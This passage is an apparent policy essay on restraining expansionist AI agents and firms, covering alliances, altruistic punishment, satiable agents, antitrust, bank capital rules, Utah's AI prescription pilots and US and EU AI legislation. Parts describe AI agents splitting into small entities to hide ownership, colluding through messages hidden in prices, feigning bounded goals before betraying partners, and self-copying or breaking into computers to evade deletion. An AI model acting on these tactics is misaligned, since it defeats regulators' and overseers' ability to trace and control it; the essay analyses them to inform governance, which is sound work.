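In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui describes how five Chinese states tried to dominate the others after 656 BC. All five failed because of enemy alliances, overexpansion or internal divisions. Then Qin, a weaker state on the western edge, reformed its government and army from 356 BC onward. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit, and it gave peasants land, taxed them heavily and drafted them into the army. Over the next 135 years, Qin started 51 wars that involved great powers. Its enemies responded jointly to only eight of them, and Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances.

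Qin's targets spent much of this time fighting one another. Qin also lied to them. It offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* was about 0.3 miles) to leave an alliance with Qi, then handed over 6. Its early weakness helped too, because other states could believe that it only wanted to recover its old position. For decades Qi looked more dangerous, and Qin encouraged the alliance that crushed Qi in 284 BC. By uniting against the most visible expansionist, the other states made it easier for Qin to expand. Qin became the obvious threat only after Qi's defeat, and by then the other states were too weak to stop it.

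China's balance of power had held for about three centuries before Qin's rise, but a long record of stopping bids for domination is only limited reassurance when one failure can end the system. If each of twenty independent bids has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%.

States don't always want to stop the leader, either. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) examined five centuries of alliances and found that European states often combined against the strongest land power but much less often against the leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, alliances against the leader became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers caring more about access to markets than about taking other great powers' territory.

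An AI company that sells useful services may be in a similar position, since other firms gain from its growth and may prefer to partner with it. It would be more like a land power if it regularly used what it learned from its customers to take over their businesses.

### Who pays to punish

Suppose an expansionist will cost each of 20 firms $5 million, and stopping it would cost $30 million. If the firms split that cost equally, each would pay $1.5 million and save $5 million. But no firm would pay $30 million alone to save $5 million, and each would prefer that the other 19 paid.

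Small human groups have often held back members who tried to dominate them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed accounts of foraging bands and other small societies in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) and found that their members did this deliberately. They criticized or mocked a man who gave orders, and if that failed, they ignored him, moved away from him or, in extreme cases, killed him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to lead by force. They could still respect a skilled hunter who shared his meat and didn't boss people around.

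These groups had advantages in restraining bullies that a market of AI agents lacks. Everyone knew everyone else, so a bully couldn't hide. Nomads could store little wealth, and even the strongest man was vulnerable while he slept. An AI agent can save money indefinitely, keep backup copies of itself and work through companies that nobody connects with it.

Strangers will sometimes pay to punish too. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) had 240 students decide, in groups of four, how much to contribute to a shared project. The groups changed every round, so nobody could gain later by teaching a groupmate to contribute more. When students could pay one unit to take three from a groupmate, most did so at least once, usually against people who had contributed little. Contributions rose when students could punish and fell when they couldn't.

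But punishers in that experiment didn't have to fear revenge. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, let participants retaliate against their punishers. They then punished less and cooperated less. A large expansionist can retaliate more strongly than anyone else, so waiting until it is large makes punishing it harder and more dangerous.

Selection can also work against the punishers. If punishing expansionists uses 1% of an agent's resources each year, agents that leave the punishing to others grow one percentage point faster. The punishers' share of all resources would then fall from half to 1% in about 460 years. Punishing takes fewer resources when there are few expansionists, and Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) showed in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* that this can help punishers persist. Holding expansionists back therefore takes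 the fewest resources while they are still rare.

Appointing enforcers to restrain expansionists avoids having to wait for volunteers. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "governance graph" for groups of AI agents, which specifies who may take which actions, what monitors can observe, which actions bring penalties, and how evidence is reviewed. It aims to make obeying the rules each agent's best option, whatever its goals. But somebody must still fund the enforcers and keep them honest. The paper warns that agents that behave well alone may collude in a group, and may hide messages to one another in prices or product descriptions. Enforcers that are AI agents could also collude this way.

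### Whether satiable agents are easier to trust

Others can also disadvantage an expansionist just by preferring to deal with someone else. This was the main argument for "homeostatic" agents in an online debate among people interested in AI safety. A homeostatic agent has several drives that work like thirst, each switching on when something runs low and off when the agent has enough. Such an agent might betray a partner who stands between it and water, but the partner can predict this. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible might cooperate with a partner for decades, then betray it because it calculates that this would produce 0.01% more paperclips. The advocate of homeostatic agents expected them to have a considerable advantage as long as cooperation is beneficial.

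Critics replied that an agent with an open-ended goal could imitate a homeostatic one and would have to stop pretending only when a rare opportunity arose. The advocate thought constant pretense would take much extra work. Another objection was that predictable agents are easy to exploit, because a rival that knows what triggers each drive could fake a shortage and make the agent panic. The advocate answered that any agent, including one with an open-ended goal, can be fooled where its picture of the world is wrong.

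A satiable agent that plans far ahead is harder to predict, and harder to distinguish from a maximizer, than one that reacts to today's needs. An agent that drinks only when thirsty is easy to predict, but one that wants to make sure it will never be thirsty has a reason to buy the well, guard it and look for a second one. Each extra safeguard adds less than the one before, so the critic who called such an agent a maximizer in a thin disguise overstated the case.

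Agents with open-ended goals can also make credible commitments. Suppose an agent could gain $300,000 by betraying a partner. It can deposit slightly more than that with a third party, who will give the money to the partner if the agent breaks the agreement. Betrayal would then lose the agent money, whatever its goals. If the deposit earns 4% a year and the agent could have earned 10% elsewhere, the commitment costs it about $18,000 a year. A satiable agent that partners already trust doesn't need the deposit, so its advantage is roughly $18,000 a year. The advantage is larger when betrayal would be hard to prove, or when the possible gain is too large for any deposit to cover.

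A satiable agent has to earn that trust too. Partners can't infer its goal from its promises, and an owner can change the goal later. If partners can't tell a satiable agent from an imitator, they will ask both for a deposit.

Trust may also help a satiable agent's survival more than its share. Suppose customers prefer the warehouse-stocking agent. Once it reaches its $50 million, it turns away new business, and those customers go to their next choice, which may be an expansionist.

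### Growing out of sight

If opposition depends on visible size, an expansionist can avoid it by splitting into smaller agents. In the earlier example, a single agent with $1 billion would earn $100 million a year and face $500 million of opposition. Ten agents with $100 million each would keep $5 million apiece, as long as nobody noticed that they had the same owner. To restrain this owner, opponents need to trace who controls each agent as well as measure its size.

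Secrecy may slow an agent's growth as much as open opposition would, because a hidden agent can't advertise widely, build a reputation or easily borrow money. This matters less to agents that rely on theft or fraud than to those that need customers.

Selection can also produce evasion without anybody planning it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarizes a warning by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that imperfect control of AI reproduction will select most strongly for whatever escapes control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorized copies of an agent are spreading, and 100 of them are hard to detect. Each week every copy makes one more, and then defenders delete half of the ordinary copies and 5% of the hard-to-detect ones. The number of ordinary copies stays at a million, while the number of hard-to-detect copies grows by 90% a week and passes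 a million in the fifteenth week. If defenders deleted only 10% of the ordinary copies, the hard-to-detect ones would take about 170 weeks to catch up, but the number of ordinary copies would grow by 80% a week.

This is partly why Müller and his coauthors want complete control, but in this example defenders can succeed without being perfect. If they deleted 60% of the hard-to-detect copies each week, the number of those copies would fall by a fifth each week. Defenders need to remove even the best evaders faster than they reproduce, and to keep doing so as better evaders appear.

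Boudry expects an AI population to spread in the wild sooner or later, through an accident or malice, and accepts that it would probably be very hard to eliminate. He doubts it would be a catastrophe. He argues that the closest comparison is computer viruses, some of which change their own code to avoid detection. For decades, defenders have updated their tools long before any virus could infect every computer. Boudry expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt the wild ones. He thinks that for wild AIs to win permanently, one would have to improve itself too quickly for anyone to respond, and he notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct.

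The comparison is less reassuring about growth than about short-term attacks, because an ordinary virus doesn't invest its gains, hire people or offer a service that its victims come to depend on. Boudry also mentions that humans were an exception to his biological rule when they helped drive many large animals extinct. He replies that wild AIs would face domesticated AIs, which, unlike mammoths, would be capable opponents. That reply works only if people are willing to use the domesticated AIs and those AIs have enough resources.

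Müller and colleagues are also less confident that there is time to prepare. In July 2026 they cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which systems broke into computers to make unauthorized copies. They say that neither result came from evolution, but that such abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Because the possible damage is so severe, they want regulators to act before the danger is certain.

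### Cheap defense protects expansionists too

How much opponents can achieve by force depends on whether defending resources takes fewer resources than seizing them. In a discussion of Carlsmith's argument for restraining power maximizers, one participant put the chance that defense will have the advantage in space at about 80%, because attackers must cross enormous distances and whoever arrives first can protect a star system with few resources. On that view, unrestrained competition with power maximizers would lose about 20% of the future's value on average, much less than Carlsmith seemed to fear.

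The same participant conceded that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they couldn't dodge. Some weapons might also start a chain reaction that destroyed everything in its path, including the attacker's own territory. An owner who can prevent theft may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker willing to destroy what they can't take.

Cheap defense also has a drawback for anyone who hopes to punish an expansionist later. Let D be the defender's advantage, meaning that an attacker must spend D units to overcome one unit of defense. An expansionist with a share x of all resources can hold off everyone else combined if:

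D × x > 1 − x, or x > 1/(1 + D)

If defenders have an advantage of 3, an expansionist can conquer a neighbor that holds 5% of resources once its own share exceeds 15%. An alliance can still stop it by force until its share exceeds 25%. If the advantage is 20, even a neighbor with 5% is safe unless allies join the attack, but no alliance can overpower an expansionist that holds more than about 5%.

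When defense takes few resources, it therefore protects what bounded agents already own, but it also makes an expansionist's growth harder to reverse. When attack takes few resources, an alliance can reverse a large expansionist's growth, but it must form before the expansionist absorbs its members. The calculation assumes that everyone puts all their resources into the fight. It also leaves out boycotts, lawsuits and public criticism, which don't require anyone to overcome an expansionist's defenses.

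### How long a backlash takes

Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, grew quickly after its launch in 2022. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old user who had died sued the company, and other families later sued too. In November 2025, the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended chats with its characters. In January 2026, it agreed to settle lawsuits from several families.

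The families objected to harm to children rather than to growth, so a company that grew without such visible harm might not have faced similar opposition. Even with serious harm at issue, the limit on chats came 13 months after the October 2024 lawsuit.

Such a delay matters more the faster expansionists grow. Suppose people begin to oppose expansionists who hold 20% of resources, and the opposition takes two years to have any effect. By then, the expansionists hold 26% if the ratio of their resources to everyone else's rises by a fifth each year, and 50% if it doubles each year.

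## Can antitrust, licensing and capital rules limit growth?

Laws can restrain expansionists before they provoke a backlash. A rule can limit how large a company becomes, how fast it grows, or what it does to grow. To prevent an expansionist majority and not just delay it, a rule has to cancel the expansionists' growth advantage, as a large enough levy would, or take resources from them some other way.

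### Antitrust

The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolize a market in the United States. In the Grinnell case of 1966, the Supreme Court held that a company breaks this rule if it has monopoly power and gained or kept it willfully, rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident." The law sets no maximum size, so a company can win 90% of a market by making something better, but it may not protect that position by, for example, signing every distributor to an exclusive contract.

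Antitrust enforcement also works slowly. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won in August 2024 and obtained remedies in September 2025. The judge restricted Google's exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some data with rivals, but didn't make it sell its Chrome browser. In the nearly five years the case took, expansionists with a growth advantage of 20% a year would go from holding 20% of all resources to holding 40%.

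Regulators can act sooner on mergers because they review large purchases before they happen. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids purchases that may substantially reduce competition. In 1963, the Supreme Court ruled against a merger that would have given one bank at least 30% of the Philadelphia market, though the bank could still legally reach that share by attracting customers. Companies can also get much of the benefit of buying another company without acquiring it. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and reportedly paid the startup about $650 million, mainly to license its models.

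Antitrust law deals with individual firms, but the selection argument is about a type of firm. Suppose 20 expansionist companies each hold 5% of every market. None has a monopoly, but together they hold all of every market. Splitting one of them in two wouldn't help if both halves still reinvested every dollar. Antitrust may even strengthen selection, since its purpose is to keep companies competing.

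The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on large companies that run services such as search engines, app stores and social networks. A company normally qualifies as a "gatekeeper" if it has either yearly EU sales of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above its rivals', and it needs users' consent to combine their personal data from different services. It can keep growing, but it loses some ways of using its size to grow faster.

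### Caps on banks

Explicit limits on size are rare. The best-known American one, from 1994, stops a bank from buying a bank in another state if together they would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. A bank can still pass 10% by winning depositors, as JPMorgan Chase did. The cap has an exception for failing banks, which let JPMorgan Chase buy First Republic in 2023 even though JPMorgan was already over the limit.

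The Federal Reserve imposed a much stricter cap on Wells Fargo in 2018, after the bank's employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Wells Fargo could not grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its management. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025. A regulator can evidently stop a huge company from growing for seven years. But JPMorgan Chase's assets rose from about $2.5 trillion to more than $4 trillion over the same period, so a cap on one company may leave more business for a rival that wants to grow.

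### Capital rules

Banks also have to fund part of their assets with equity, the money that belongs to shareholders, instead of borrowing it all. If equity must be at least 5% of assets, assets can't exceed 20 times equity. A bank at this limit can grow only as fast as its equity does. Unless it sells new shares, that means:

maximum growth rate = return on equity × share of profit retained

Suppose a bank earns 5% a year on its assets and pays 4.5% on what it borrows. With $5 of equity and $95 of debt, it earns $5.00, pays $4.28 in interest and keeps about $0.72, a return on equity of 14.5%. If regulators double the equity requirement to 10% of assets, the bank has $10 of equity and $90 of debt, and its return on equity falls to 9.5%.

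Under the stricter rule, an expansionist bank that retains all its profit can grow by at most 9.5% a year instead of 14.5%. A rival that pays out 60% of its profit can grow by at most 3.8% instead of 5.8%. The expansionist's growth advantage shrinks from 8.7 percentage points to 5.7, so it needs about 81 years instead of 53 to go from 1% of their combined assets to half. The stricter rule slows the expansionist's growth but does not cap its size.

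Capital rules also discourage gambling with other people's money, though a 5% requirement does little against very risky bets. In the earlier example, an AI-run company stakes $100 million on an unfavorable bet, and its owner puts up only $10 million of that. The bet would stay attractive to the owner until they had to put up about $82 million. Actual banking rules deal with this partly by requiring more equity for riskier assets.

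A limit on borrowing does little to restrain leading AI companies, which have raised enormous sums by selling shares. A closer equivalent for AI agents would be a requirement to hold money or insurance against the harm they might cause. The cost would rise as an agent took on more work, and it would rise fastest for agents that insurers considered dangerous.

### Expansion by permission

Utah has begun to require something like this in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company's AI product for a limited time. Under a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

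| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| 2 | 500 | Prescriptions already issued, every day |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of prescriptions, every week |

In the first stage, ten times as many patients would need ten times as much physician time. That link weakens in the third stage, when physicians check only a sample. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. A disagreement rate of 4% would mean 4 disputed recommendations among 100 patients but 4,000 among 100,000. The evidence from the early stages matters so much because a physician might never see most of those 4,000.

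According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company usually has to reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians before its oversight loosens, and missing a benchmark "stops the advance." Participants must insure themselves against harm from the AI before they enroll a patient. A participant's agreement with the office lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice or end it at any time for any reason. In its guidance for applicants, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the office asks for a plan to move back a stage if performance gets worse.

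Permission in one area need not carry over to another. Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, which uses AI to renew prescriptions, originally let the whole service advance after 250 reviewed prescriptions. Utah later required 250 for each group of medications. If there were ten groups, Doctronic would need 2,500 reviewed prescriptions before all of them could advance. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* notes that the pilot was still in its first phase after about three months, even though nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

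Nolla's system likewise can't expand to pills or severe acne under its present terms. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, bars the company from using its exemption for any service not described in its proposal. Under such rules, an expansionist can grow only into areas a regulator has approved.

A licensing agency could apply the same method to AI agents in general, by letting an agent double its customers only after a period without serious problems. To hold growth to 20% a year, it could allow at most one doubling every 3.8 years. Expansionists would still gain share from agents that had stopped growing, and people would wait longer for useful services. About one in three Americans live in places with too little health care, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, and the delay would harm some of them.

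### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would introduce a form of government permission for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who tests models | Control over release | Limits on capability growth | Status on December 4, 2026 |
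|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models | Not directly addressed | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developer needs approval first | Not directly addressed | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a model | Regulator can require them | Discussion draft |

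The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating growth directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, require companies to adopt "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing frontier models. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would first need a way to measure capability growth. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

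A limit on AI capabilities wouldn't stop a company from acquiring more resources. Even if its models stopped improving, it could run a million more copies of them, buy competitors and enter new markets. The limit would reduce expansionists' growth advantage only to the extent that the advantage comes from better models. Any advantage they get from reinvesting more of their profits would remain.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This could act somewhat like a capital rule if companies had to set money aside for possible claims. According to the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor, the government could also fine violators, and states could adopt stronger protections.

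Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If expansionists started with 20% of resources and the ratio of their resources to everyone else's doubled each year, they would hold 41% after 18 months.

None of the three proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached a vote of the full House. Bills that don't pass will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Some oversight already exists without a new law. Hashim and colleagues say that requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, and that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

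### Powers in Europe

The European Union has had binding rules for longer. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require its developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

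For a company with sales of €10 billion, the largest fine is €300 million. If breaking a rule earned it an extra €1 billion, it would still gain €700 million after paying the fine. Losing access to the European market would be a much more serious threat.

The AI Act regulates the risks that models pose but doesn't limit the size of the companies that sell them. It also generally exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally to improve its next one without the kind of approval that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors want, at least if the internal use counted as research.

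### Splitting into many small agents

A rule that applies only above a certain size gives companies a reason to stay below that size. Suppose a law applies to companies that spend at least $1 billion developing AI. An owner who spends $2 billion could split the money among 20 companies that spend $100 million each.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this by counting a company's spending over the previous 36 months together with that of its affiliates (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the threshold for a "large" developer at $1 billion in spending plus $50 million in revenue. If the 20 companies were affiliates, the law would treat them as one developer that had spent $2 billion. The Digital Markets Act similarly forbids a company to split up a service to avoid the Act's thresholds, and Utah's agreement with Nolla binds both the parent company and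 its subsidiary.

Ratios are harder to avoid by splitting up a company. Ten banks that each fund 5% of their assets with equity have the same total equity as one bank of their combined size under the same rule. But a group of companies can count the same money twice. Suppose a parent company has $5 of equity and borrows $95, then invests the whole $100 as equity in a subsidiary. The subsidiary borrows $1,900. Each company meets the 5% rule, but $5 of shareholders' money supports $2,000 of assets. Regulators prevent this by examining the accounts of the group as a whole.

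Splitting is harder to detect when the parts are AI agents that cooperate without a common owner. The July FRONTIER Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pierucci and colleagues cite Google DeepMind work suggesting that general ability could come from many specialized agents that coordinate and share tools, rather than from a single model. Each agent's model might be well below the threshold. If the group caused harm, it might also be unclear who was responsible, because each agent would have contributed only a part.

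### Moving abroad

A rule can apply where a company develops its AI or where its customers are. A company can avoid the first kind of rule by moving its developers, but not the second. The AI Act covers models sold in the EU even if their developers are in California, and a company that wants to treat patients in Utah needs permission there, wherever its servers are.

Rules about customers protect only the places that adopt them. Suppose countries with half of the world's resources limit expansionists to 10% of those resources, and the rest set no limit. Expansionists could still approach 55% of the world's resources. Their share would rise further if the unrestricted economies grew faster, which is why Bostrom thinks a power that restrains its own expansionists will fall behind.

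Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argue that slowing US developers would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese developers would have less capable American models to distill from and weaker algorithms to steal. They hope to start with domestic regulation and later extend it to other countries. The argument is convincing while Chinese companies are behind, but if a slowdown let them catch up, they would have less to copy and more reason to develop new methods themselves.

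State and federal rules can also conflict within one country. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules for Nolla but not federal ones, and questioned whether the system needs federal review as a medical device.

### Identifying agents and their owners

All these rules depend on knowing who controls an agent. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed IDs for AI systems, which would let people look up information about a particular running copy. Investigators could find out whom to question after an accident, and anyone dealing with a malfunctioning agent could find out whom to ask to shut it down. If the IDs of 100 agents with $10 million each led to the same owner, a regulator could treat them as a single holding of $1 billion.

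Dishonest owners have no reason to register their agents voluntarily. IDs would work better if banks, payment companies and cloud providers refused to serve agents without them. An unregistered agent could still pay a registered person to act for it, much as people now hide money by putting it in other people's names.

Companies make ownership harder to trace. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a person could form an American limited liability company, put software in control through its operating agreement, and then withdraw. The company would have no human members but could still own property and sign contracts. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that governments often can't tell who controls the companies they register, and that such companies can quickly move to a country with looser rules. In 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies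 formed in the United States from a new requirement to report their real owners.

One remedy is to require a human owner or director. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. Such a ban would make blind selection harder, because self-funding agents could not legally keep what they earned. It would not affect the bicycle company, whose human owner wants it to grow forever.

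Stricter ownership rules can limit growth more directly. Most US states let only lawyers own law firms, which keeps out investors who might pay for rapid expansion. Many states have a similar rule for medical practices, but investors often get around it by having a doctor own the practice on paper while a separate company supplies the staff and equipment, runs the business and collects much of the profit. An AI-run firm could also have a human who owns it only on paper.

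### Who influences the regulator

Companies have a strong reason to weaken rules that limit them. In October 2026, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. The leak is evidence that Anthropic tried to influence lawmakers, not that it captured them, and the stronger proposals appeared within two months of the leak. Lawmakers also need to hear from companies, because companies know the most about their own models.

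Utah's pilots show a milder version of the problem, because the office that supervises them is supposed both to protect the public and to foster innovation. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Board (2026) complained that the state had approved Doctronic's pilot without consulting it, and warned against letting financial motives override patient safety. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it had no interest in any company's financial results. The board has since formed a working group that reviews proposals with the office, and the office publishes its agreements. Outside review and published agreements make it harder for a company to get special treatment unnoticed.

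Even an honest regulator can acquire too much power. An official who can stop any company's model can also protect a favored company by stopping its rivals. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary, a presidential appointee, issue emergency orders. The sponsors promise due process, and companies could presumably challenge an order in court. A government might also limit private AI while expanding its own, in which case the state might become the largest expansionist. Carlsmith had this danger in mind when he compared the remedy to Cronus.

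### Protecting large companies by accident

Rules meant to restrain large companies can help them if compliance is a heavier burden for newcomers. Suppose a safety program costs every company $20 million a year. A company with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 40% of it on the program, while one with $10 billion would spend 0.2%.

The FRONTIER Act's original sponsors tried to avoid this by applying their rules only to developers that spend heavily on AI. The Office of Rep. Obernolte says this leaves smaller innovators free to build new technologies. But a threshold can discourage small companies from growing. French firms face many extra labor rules once they have 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that unusually many firms stop just short of that number. A spending threshold for AI developers may similarly lead ambitious newcomers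 to limit their growth while leaving the largest expansionist firms in place.

New bounded firms can take resources from expansionists, so barriers to entry may increase the expansionists' final share of resources. In the earlier example where that share levels off at 75%, regulation that cut the replacement rate from 5% to 2% a year would raise it to 90%.

Rules that make it easier to leave a company work in the opposite direction. Utah's Digital Choice Act of 2026 lets social media users download their data and take it to a competing service. A similar rule for AI agents could let a business move its records, instructions and working history to another provider. If this raised the replacement rate from 5% to 10% and the customers who left chose bounded agents, expansionists would level off at 50% instead of 75%.
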